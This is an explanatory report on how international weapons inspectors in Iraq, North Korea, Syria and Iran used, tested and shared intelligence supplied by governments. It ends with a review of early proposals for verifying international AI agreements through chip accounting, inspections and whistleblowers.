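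The secret was less safe than the officials had assumed. Some of UNSCOM's technicians noticed transmissions they could not explain. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that the Americans were running a listening operation from the UN's offices and reported this to Tehran. British intelligence intercepted the report and asked the NSA about it in 1997, but got no explanation.

### What was admitted and what was denied

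The United States admitted the first operation in stages. On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that UNSCOM had helped American eavesdropping. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) records that officials at first acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence through the inspectors, but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work and denied any joint plan to overthrow Saddam. Within a day, officials confirmed that the United States had monitored the security services' radio traffic and kept what UNSCOM did not need.

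US officials never admitted the second operation. In January a senior official had said the United States did not put agents on UN teams. After the March report, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat that denial. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the operation.

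RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reports that Butler replied "Absolutely not!" when asked whether UNSCOM had facilitated spying. This is hard to accept unless he meant spying for purposes other than disarmament, because he was one of the few people who received the 1998 intercepts. He told Gellman that he had never approved help that served a government's own ends. Annan's advisers said Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had aided American efforts against the Iraqi regime. Annan's spokesman rejected that account of Annan's views, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

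Ekéus changed his position. In 1999 he doubted the second operation because Iraqi technicians regularly took the camera links apart and would have noticed anything odd. In 2000 he would not say whether it had happened, but called it "stupid beyond belief" if it had. In a 2002 interview he accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections. He said the Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam was (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002). His accusation is more credible because he had spent six years fighting Iraq's deceptions. But it concerns different information, so it does not settle whether the military interception took place. Iraq's ambassador to the UN soon cited the interview as proof that spies had joined UNSCOM as experts (Aldouri, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, 2002).

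The inspectors had left Iraq by the time these reports appeared. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq would not let them back. The reports gave Russia and others grounds to attack UNSCOM, as Ekéus complained. Secrecy had also weakened UNSCOM's position in the Security Council. Ritter recalls that UNSCOM could not tell the Council why it wanted to enter a site, because it believed that France, Russia and China were working against it. When Iraq called an inspection a provocation, UNSCOM could reply only vaguely.

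### UN employees and one-way intelligence

In January 1999 the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat, to chair a panel on how inspections could resume. The panel, which included Duelfer, recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and rely less on experts on loan. It also wanted intelligence to flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors, although the two sides could talk to clarify a report. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links this advice to the spying reports.

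The Security Council adopted the main staffing reform in December 1999 with Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) (Arms Control Association, *UN Resolution 1284*). UNMOVIC's staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from taking instructions from governments. The IAEA's Statute has the same rule for its own staff. Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained.

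Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman and drew up its organisational plan. The UN would pay the staff, and Blix would accept experts on loan only in special circumstances. Former UNSCOM staff on government contracts could apply for the new posts but had no right to them. Only Blix and one office would receive intelligence from governments. The head of that office would assess each report critically and share sensitive ones only with Blix and people Blix named. A separate unit would interpret aerial and satellite images so that UNMOVIC would not have to depend on any country's analysts.

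The plan repeated the one-way rule but let UNMOVIC's office tell governments what kinds of information would interest it. Governments would learn something from these requests about what the inspectors knew and were looking for, so the flow of information could never be completely one-way. Unlike UNSCOM, however, UNMOVIC under Blix offered nothing in exchange.

One reason for the rule was that inspectors see barracks, air defences and ordinary weapons while searching for banned ones, and this information could help anyone planning an attack. In *Seeking the Truth* (Powell 2004), Blix says Saddam had a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence services about conventional weapons, which could then become targets. Blix tried to reassure the Iraqis that governments would give his inspectors tips on where to look and get nothing in return. The rule also made it easier for inspectors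 to refuse requests from their own governments, because they had no legitimate reason to report to them.

Governments may share less with an agency that gives them nothing in return. Ekéus had given them edited inspection reports partly so that their analysts could offer better advice. An agency that shares nothing also cannot help governments improve their own questioning, and Ritter's experience suggests that such help could be valuable. One government had questioned an Iraqi defector for years and thought he had little to offer. Ritter interviewed the same man and came away with a folder full of information, because he knew which questions to ask.

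But UNSCOM had given governments a great deal and still received only part of what they collected, including recordings its own inspectors had made. Governments that supply intelligence also have their own motives. Israel wanted UNSCOM to find Iraqi weapons because Iraq had fired missiles at it in 1991. Amorim's panel thought governments would share more with an organisation they trusted to keep secrets. An agency can work on earning that trust without giving governments anything in return. A government could also learn the results of its tips from UNMOVIC's quarterly reports to the Security Council, though every other Council member received them too.

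It is hard to tell how much intelligence UNMOVIC lost because of the rule. In *Anticipating Inspections*, an Arms Control Association interview from before inspections resumed, Blix said that he had talked to intelligence agencies but received nothing significant. He later told PBS, in *hans blix responding to iraq*, that a member state could help him most by telling him where Iraq kept its weapons. The agencies may have held back because of the rule or to protect their sources, or they may have known nothing significant.

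### How the tips performed

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for about four months, from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. According to the Associated Press (2010), they checked about three dozen sites that British and American intelligence had said contained banned weapons. The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs* quotes Blix as saying that they found something in only three cases.

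Blix described the three finds to PBS. One was a dump of conventional ammunition, and another was rocket material that Iraq had imported illegally but that was not for weapons of mass destruction. The third, which he considered important, was a collection of documents about using lasers to enrich uranium. None of the tips led to a weapon of mass destruction. Blix had himself suspected that Iraq was hiding anthrax, but in January 2003 he began to doubt the intelligence, wondering what the other tips were like if these were the best.

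A low success rate did not by itself show that the intelligence was bad. Ekéus told the Yale-UN Oral History that about 90% of the sites that looked suspicious from the air turned out to be innocent when UNSCOM examined them more closely. UNMOVIC's success rate was similar, with three finds in about three dozen visits, although the two figures count different things. But UNSCOM was following up suspicions, while the governments supplying UNMOVIC's tips were publicly confident that Iraq had the weapons. If they knew where the weapons were, far more of their best leads should have led to finds.

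After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that could go wherever it liked, found no weapons of mass destruction, as SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recounts. This counted against two explanations for why the earlier inspectors had found none: that Iraq had emptied the sites before they arrived, and that governments had kept their best information to themselves. Iraq had certainly emptied sites in the 1990s, when, according to Ritter, it had a standard procedure for clearing one in 15 minutes. David Kay, who had led the group, told Congress in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", which he blamed partly on a shortage of human agents in Iraq. SIPRI's article responds that UN inspectors had been on the ground for months before the war and that governments ignored much of what they reported.

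The one-way rule could not make the tips UNMOVIC received more accurate. But UNMOVIC could send its own inspectors to check them, and its findings were harder to dismiss as the work of a foreign intelligence service. Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that even visits to empty sites had some value, because they helped show that banned items were not there.

### The Niger documents

The IAEA, which ran the nuclear inspections, tested one accusation largely by studying documents. The United States and Britain had said Iraq was trying to obtain uranium from Africa, and American officials had named Niger. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters that appeared to record a deal between Iraq and Niger. IAEA staff compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter carried the name of a foreign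 minister who had left office more than a decade before its date.

On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed. The IAEA had taken about a month to reach this conclusion. The inspectors could expose the forgery because they had the letters themselves. If they had received only a summary of the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, they would not have seen the mistakes that revealed the forgery. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence to support the claim, but gave none of it to the IAEA, saying that it was not British in origin.

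## How the nuclear agency used governments' intelligence, 1992 to 2026

Governments have often been less open with the IAEA than the United States was with the Niger letters. They gave the IAEA satellite images, documents and tips about undeclared nuclear work in North Korea, Syria and Iran, but often limited what it could show the accused state. The IAEA had to decide how far to rely on material that the accused state might never see.

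### North Korea's buried waste

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, and that year the government declared its nuclear material and plants. IAEA inspectors went to Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, and found that the declaration did not match their results. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the analysis suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, a bomb material that forms in reactor fuel and that a chemical plant can separate out.

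Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, from which inspectors could have learned more about how much North Korea had made. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two places they asked to see as Building 500, next to the chemical plant, and a dump known as the Old Waste Site. American satellites had photographed the dump while North Korea was disguising it. In an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls staff showing the Board the pictures. The first showed a waste area, which North Korea then covered with earth, grass and trees. The official thought this was enough to persuade the Board to support a special inspection.

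The IAEA had never used that power at an undeclared site, and it first proposed an informal visit by officials. The IAEA said in a statement that this seemed less dramatic and easier for North Korea to accept. When that failed, a mission went to Pyongyang in January 1993 and asked for samples from the two sites. Hans Blix, then the Director General, made the formal request on 9 February. North Korea agreed to go on discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the sites, according to an IAEA report to the Security Council in the United Nations digital library.

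North Korea protested that the pictures came from the United States, with which it was still formally at war. The protest was weaker than it sounded, because routine inspections had already revealed the plutonium problem, which was reason enough to ask for a special inspection, and the pictures showed inspectors where to look. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

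On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It could do so without proving what lay under the trees because the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gave members a second ground, that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The inspectors still did not get in. Relations worsened until 1994, when former US president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea and opened the way to a negotiated settlement.

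### Syria, after the bombing

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert. The United States did not tell the IAEA what it knew about the building until 24 April 2008, the day it briefed committees of Congress. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) called the building a covert reactor capable of producing plutonium and said that North Korea had helped Syria. In a statement on the IAEA's website (2008), ElBaradei, still the Director General, deplored the delay. According to Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*, he also complained that Israel's use of force had undermined "the due process of verification".

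The IAEA lost much of its evidence because of the delay of more than seven months. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) describes large-scale clearing and levelling after the attack. The first commercial satellite pictures the IAEA could obtain dated from 24 October, almost seven weeks after the bombing. For the weeks in between, it relied on pictures from governments.

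Inspectors reached Dair Alzour on 23 June 2008. Syria let them into every building that was still standing but gave them no documents. It also did not agree to visits to three other places that governments had linked to the site. Satellite pictures showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those places shortly after the IAEA asked to see them. The IAEA accepted that this might have had an innocent explanation and asked Syria for one.

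The IAEA checked the American claim against physical evidence. The building had been large enough for a reactor of the alleged type. Syria argued that the area lacked reliable electricity and treated water, but inspectors saw pumps that could cool a 25-megawatt reactor and enough electrical capacity to run them. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria replied that the particles must have come from Israel's missiles, and pointed out that four samples taken within 30 metres of a positive one contained none. The IAEA planned to ask Israel about the missiles. In November 2008 it concluded that the site had features of a reactor but said it could not exclude another purpose.

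Originator control limited what Syria could see. The IAEA intended to show it the relevant satellite pictures, but only those whose suppliers had recently given permission. ElBaradei asked other governments to hand over what they had and to let him share it with Syria. Syria's own information was less well protected, as the results of samples taken on its territory had leaked to the media. Syria complained about the leak and saw it as a sign that others were using the IAEA for political purposes.

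In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The IAEA never requested a special inspection. Firmer proof came only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. On 29 August 2026 inspectors saw cooling equipment that the new authorities had dug up, and the IAEA confirmed that it was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The IAEA also confirmed that three other locations were linked to the site. This resolved its outstanding questions, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026).

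The American intelligence was right, but the IAEA took 18 years to establish that, and did so only after a change of government in Syria. Sharing the intelligence earlier might have let inspectors see the building while it still stood. It might also have alerted Syria that the building had been discovered, so a government planning an attack has a strong reason to withhold what it knows.

A later discovery in Syria went better. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) describes how the new government reported a cache of nuclear material left by its predecessor and let inspectors in. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the news site Axios reported that Israel had been watching a storage place called "Site 99" and had threatened to bomb it. Axios's sources said the United States, Israel, Syria and the IAEA had reached understandings that the IAEA would deal with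 the material. If that is correct, the governments with the intelligence gave inspectors a chance to act before anyone used force.

### The documents Iran could not have

Iran has been the longest test of how the IAEA uses governments' intelligence. In 2003 and 2004 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had been using undeclared nuclear material in experiments since at least the early 1980s. In 2005 it learned of a collection of documents, supplied by the United States, that became known as the "alleged studies". The collection included videos and more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings. It appeared to record three projects: making a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning a missile's nose to carry a new payload. Each project could have had another explanation, but together they suggested work on a nuclear weapon.

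The IAEA wanted Iran to explain the documents, but ElBaradei told governments in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that much of the material had arrived only in electronic form and that he did not have permission to give Iran copies. Between February and May 2008, the IAEA showed Iran part of the material instead. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment in which it confirmed the names of some people, places and organisations but called the documents forged and concentrated on faults in their form and format.

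Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, later argued that the United States had withheld the originals because it had only forgeries, according to the International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. A 2008 article on the American website Common Dreams suggests another possible reason. Citing one American source, it reported that Washington would not give Iran a copy of a letter with handwritten notes on it because it feared that Iranian security officers would recognise the handwriting and find whoever had written the notes.

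This is the most concrete example of the due-process problem. A document examiner would want the handwriting to test whether the letter was genuine, but Iran could use it to hunt for a suspected informant. A typed summary would protect the source, but Iran could not test it for forgery. Iran had no chance to test the evidence against it the way the IAEA had tested the Niger letters.

Iran could answer the accusation without a copy of the documents. A state knows what its own laboratories have done, and it can open workshops, produce records and let inspectors interview staff. ElBaradei pressed the suppliers to let him share the documents, and pressed Iran to say which facts in them were correct. But giving inspectors that kind of access is a burden for a state that believes the accusation is false, since it may have to open military sites because an enemy has named them. Iran stopped discussing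 the substance of the matter after August 2008.

The IAEA's staff also seem to have disagreed about whether the documents were genuine. According to Common Dreams (2009), two departments fought over this for months, and some officials wanted the IAEA to say publicly that it could not vouch for the documents. The article also claims that the IAEA obtained hard evidence in early 2008 that someone had altered a key document. This is one journalist's account, and the IAEA eventually reached a different conclusion about the collection as a whole.

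### Why the IAEA believed the material

In November 2011 the IAEA explained, in an annex to a regular report on Iran, why it judged the information "overall, credible" (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2011). IAEA staff had met several times with the government that supplied the documents on the alleged studies, questioned it about its forensic tests on them, and asked for more about the underlying sources. The IAEA also had information from more than ten member states, including financial records, travel details and evidence of purchases. Some of it covered work that the original documents did not mention.

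The IAEA added its own evidence from publications, satellite pictures and what Iran had told it. It also interviewed people who had been involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran equipment and designs for enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and uranium with enough of it can fuel a bomb. The IAEA found that the different accounts were consistent on technical details, people, organisations and dates.

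The IAEA described its sources as independent but did not name the governments, so an outside reader cannot check whether several governments were repeating the same informant's claims.

Some claims also had much better support than others. The IAEA believed a foreign weapons expert had helped Iran with explosives. It confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He was ostensibly there to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, so his presence alone did not prove weapons work.

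By contrast, only one government supplied the claim that Iran had carried out a large explosives experiment near Marivan in 2003. The IAEA confirmed that the design supposedly used in the test existed, and governments with nuclear weapons told the agency that some warheads used that design. Its dimensions also matched the missile payload in the alleged studies. These findings made the claim more plausible, but nobody outside the supplying government had confirmed that the experiment took place.

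The suppliers also controlled how quickly the IAEA could build its case. In May 2008 the IAEA could not show Iran any link between the uranium project and the missile project. It saw documents connecting the two, an important part of the case, only after Iran had written its 117-page reply.

According to the annex, Iran had run a structured weapons programme until the end of 2003, and some of the work might still be going on. There was less information to support the second claim. In December 2015, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with six world powers, the IAEA concluded in its final assessment that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some work afterwards. It found no credible signs of weapons development after 2009. The Board then closed the matter.

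### Russia's objection to state evaluations

The 2011 analysis worried governments that had no particular sympathy for Iran, because the IAEA was evaluating every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in broadly the same way. Its analysts assembled all the relevant information about a country, including submissions from other governments, rather than judging each declared plant separately. They used this information to decide what to inspect and how often.

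Russia challenged this approach at the IAEA's General Conference in 2012, and over the next two years several other states, including Iran, Brazil and Argentina, raised concerns. Russia wanted evaluations to rest mainly on what states declared and what inspectors found. It feared that a government could plant a false report about a rival and get the IAEA to act on it. The accused state might not learn that the report existed, because the IAEA could count it against the state in a confidential evaluation without asking the state about it. In the alleged-studies case, Iran at least knew what it was accused of.

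Supporters of the approach could cite Iraq and North Korea as evidence. The Board had confirmed since 1992 that the IAEA must look for undeclared activities as well as check declared material, and inspectors cannot look for undeclared activities if they read only what the state gives them.

The IAEA's secretariat answered with a report in 2013 and a longer one in 2014. The secretariat promised that the approach would create no new legal obligations for states. It also promised to review information from third parties before using it, and to remain responsible for its own conclusions. The General Conference welcomed these clarifications in September 2014. The objectors had received reassurances, but they did not get a ban on foreign intelligence or a general right for a state to see what others had submitted about it.

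### The archive Israel took

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of it on television three months later, and Israel shared material with the IAEA. The IAEA had not asked for this covert operation, but it had to decide whether it could use the results.

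In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear material in another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, and urged the IAEA to go there. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, replied that the IAEA took no information at face value. Inspectors visited in February 2019, after Iran had emptied the building. Their samples still contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Iran had never declared at that location.

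In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more places, as it was entitled to do under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying voluntarily. Iran refused, saying that it did not have to answer allegations about past activities. In June the Board voted 25 to 2, with China and Russia against, to call on Iran to cooperate. Iran let inspectors in that August and September, after Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, travelled to Tehran. The IAEA agreed not to ask to see any other undeclared places on the basis of the information it then had. Inspectors found uranium particles at both sites.

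Sampling eased the due-process problem. Iran could dispute where the archive came from and whether Israel had altered it, but the particles came from Iranian sites, and the IAEA could discuss them without revealing anything about an informant. One of the two sites was Marivan, the place named in the 2011 annex. Iran said the particles there could have come from a mine that another country once operated at the site, and in 2023 the IAEA accepted this as possible and dropped its questions about them. Iran's answers about Turquzabad and the other site did not satisfy the IAEA. An agency checking AI would seldom have physical evidence like these particles.

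In May 2025 the IAEA reported that three sites, including Turquzabad, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June its Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

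### Did Iran's enemies use the IAEA?

One of Iran's accusations is that the IAEA's public warnings gave Iran's enemies an excuse to attack. *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, asserts that unfounded warnings preceded both the 2025 and the 2026 attacks. The timing in June 2025 was awkward, but it does not show that the IAEA and Israel coordinated. Grossi replied that his report had contained little new. He also said, days after the attacks began, that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

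The more serious accusation is that the IAEA passed secrets to Israel. In June 2025 Iranian officials announced that they had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. Iranian media published extracts that supposedly showed the IAEA giving Israel the names of scientists and confidential correspondence. The extracts came from one party to a conflict, and outsiders could not check them against the full collection. Iran was asking others to trust the kind of evidence that it had refused to accept from the United States. Grossi denied that the IAEA had worked for Israel. The IAEA had itself reported in May that Iran had collected and studied confidential IAEA documents.

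Iran's fear for its scientists is easy to understand. In the 2011 annex, the IAEA named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the executive head of the suspected weapons programme and said where he had moved his office that February. Assassins killed him in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. The annex does not show that the IAEA tipped anyone off, because a member state had supplied the information about his office, but the IAEA did publish a living person's name and workplace on the basis of a submission.

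Information can also reach an enemy without any leak. The IAEA sends its confidential reports on Iran to member states, including the United States and Israel, and journalists often see them soon afterwards. The 2011 report gave the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in particular halls at Natanz. Governments need such figures to judge whether a state is keeping its promises, but military planners could use them too. The one-way rule used in Iraq would not cover a report that the IAEA is supposed to send to its members.

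There is good evidence that confidential IAEA material reaches the press, and that the governments that bombed Iran received detailed reports through normal channels. The public evidence that such material was secretly passed to Israel is much weaker.

### The loss of access

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation on 25 June 2025, the day after the attacks ended, and the law took effect a week later. The IAEA's inspectors left the country. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November after the Board adopted another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

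On 10 June 2026 the Board demanded access to the bombed sites and an account of Iran's enriched uranium, but did not refer the case to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also describes a non-compliance finding that month, over Iran's refusal to open the sites and update its reports. On 9 September the Board did refer Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association thought action unlikely because Russia and China can veto any measure in the Council, although a similar referral in 2006 had led to a series of sanctions.

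Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), he argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. Iran has a case that inspectors cannot work normally under threat of bombing. But the threat does not explain why Iran has withheld updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could send from an office. Iran might answer that its enemies could learn from such reports what had survived and where to strike next.

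By November 2026 the IAEA knew much less than it had before the strikes. Its last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms, enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they had been unable to since June 2025. They had, however, inspected the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September 2026.

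Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the 2025 strikes, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, or whether it held any nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### Paying for what inspectors can't see

On 6 November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear programme. AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reports that the offer covered facilities, equipment and personnel, including scientists. The State Department did not say what kind of information would earn the full amount. It cited the IAEA's loss of "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stocks of components such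 as centrifuges, so the offer sought from informants some of what inspectors could no longer check.

Iran called the offer "repugnant and regrettable", according to AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). Iran also wrote to the IAEA, which described the letter in a confidential report to member states on 13 November that the Associated Press obtained the same day. In the letter, Iran stressed the confidentiality of the IAEA's work and asked that nobody disclose, misuse or exploit information about its nuclear programme.

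The IAEA did not make the offer, but Iran had reason to raise it there. IAEA staff know a lot about Iran's plants, and although their rules forbid them to sell that information, $20 million is a large temptation. Iranian scientists who meet inspectors may also come under suspicion at home. Information the United States buys could later reach the IAEA as a member-state submission that doesn't mention the payment. People who expect a reward have a motive to exaggerate, and the IAEA would find it hard to detect exaggeration without access.

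Two days later Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, accused the IAEA of producing one-sided reports under American and European influence, according to *İran*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. In a joint statement that Press TV published on 19 November, Iran, China and Russia said inspections could resume only if the attacks and threats ended and there were credible assurances that neither would happen again. The IAEA said it could restart at short notice and suggested that Iran begin with "technical and gradual measures". The agency cannot give the assurances Iran wants, because they depend on the United States and Israel.

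## The place of intelligence in early AI verification proposals, 2021 to July 2025

Early work on checking AI agreements dealt with weapons that might fire without a human decision. In *AI Verification*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how an outside inspector could tell whether AI controls a function such as a drone's use of force. Many experts thought the inspector would have to read all of the drone's software, because any unread part could contain an AI program, but few militaries would agree to that.

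Mittelsteadt proposed dividing the machine into closed and open zones. The state keeps secret parts, such as the operating system, in closed "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that those parts contain AI. The weapons controls go in an open "verification zone", where inspectors trace the source of each firing instruction. If any instruction could come from a closed zone, they treat the weapon as AI-controlled. Otherwise, they can trace every instruction back to a human operator.

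This firmly limits the inspectors, who never see the closed parts, and gives the state a reason not to close too much. But the method works only on drones that the state presents for inspection, so someone else would have to find a second fleet in another hangar.

### Tips, self-reports and a wider meaning of "national means"

By 2023 some researchers had turned from weapons to the chips and data centres behind large AI models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looked at how nuclear inspectors find undeclared sites. Inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and limited information of their own, then investigate suspicious sites.

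Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, though undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. An older system, designed around declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker recommended two preparations for AI, neither of which concerned intelligence. The first was to develop ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. The second was to start with a limited inspection system whose powers states could expand quickly, much as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

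The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would prohibit AI systems that take more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) to develop. Each state would report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips to international authorities, along with any suspected violations. The draft requires a reporting procedure that allows the detection of "undeclared or secret facilities", but it does not explain how a state's own report could reveal a site it had left out.

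Miotti's draft leaves the agency itself to later negotiations, along with a protocol for letting independent evaluators into each country. It does not limit how governments may obtain the information they report, or what the agency may do with it. It protects whistleblowers who report either to the state where the work is happening or to a trusted international body, though the first route would be of little use to someone employed on that state's own secret project.

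*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Five are classed as national technical means: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which national or international inspectors could carry out. The other two rely on chips that would report their location or signal a forbidden use.

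Wasil and colleagues apply the term "national technical means" to anything a state can do without the approval of the state it suspects. That is much wider than its use in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which protected lawful monitoring, chiefly by satellite. Their account of energy monitoring includes electricity-grid data "obtained via espionage". They also suggest paying whistleblowers, citing the American securities regulator, which gives informants between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. In a case against Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million.

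The wording could have legal consequences. The 1972 treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. If an AI treaty combined that ban with the wider definition, a government might be unable to stop a rival from paying its engineers for secrets. Few governments would sign such a text. The list also treats whistleblowers as a single category, although an engineer who contacts an agency unprompted is in a different position from one whom a foreign government has recruited and told what to look for, a practice known as covert tasking.

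Wasil and colleagues describe how a state might evade each method. It could put a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, pump the heat into a lake, buy chips through shell companies, or keep the project so small that few people could leak it. They leave the powers of an international agency to future research, so their list of methods sets no limits on the agency or the states.

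### What a state gives away when it opens the door

Three longer studies followed. Scher and Thiergart's is dated November 2024, and the other two appeared in July 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, was led from Oxford. The other July study, by Baker and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation RAND, examined six verification layers. Baker had also written the 2023 study of nuclear verification.

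All three proposals treat determined governments as the opponent. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spends billions of dollars to evade the rules. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work too.

Harack and colleagues treat a trade-off between transparency and security as central to the political problem. A state must reveal information to show that it is complying, and that information may help an enemy. An inspector who counts missiles at a base also sees the fences and the guards. The trade-off gets worse as the information becomes more sensitive and as the inspection exposes more than the treaty requires. Harack and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have learned the trade secrets of civilian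 biotechnology companies.

The trade-off also depends on how much foreign spies already know. If they have learned everything an inspection would expose, the state loses nothing more by letting inspectors in. But a government seldom knows what its rivals know, so it will probably assume that an inspection would reveal something new to them.

For AI, the first sensitive fact is the location of the chips, because a military that depends on them will not want an enemy to know where they are. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues also suggest research on data centres in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places while monitoring equipment kept checking the chips inside.

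A developer's code and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are harder to protect than a missile because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Scher and Thiergart think the code and weights could become some of the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Managed access is little help here because inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

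### Why nobody can simply show that there is no hidden project

A state can demonstrate that it has an AI capability much more easily than it can prove that it lacks one. Inspectors can visit every data centre on a state's list without learning whether the list is complete. The state can show them a law against secret projects, but it cannot easily show that no secret order overrides that law.

According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers start from declarations, which make specific claims that can be tested, and look separately for omissions. They can also keep count of a scarce resource, such as AI chips. If factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors have accounted for 9.9 million, a hidden project can have at most 100,000. The calculation fails if a state has a secret chip factory, although money and engineers that go into known factories are not available for secret ones.

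Scher and Thiergart favour this kind of accounting over searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, but a state that already had the chips could hide them in many places. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is probably too little to reveal it. Twenty such clusters working together would have 100,000 chips. Even if splitting up the work made a training run 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

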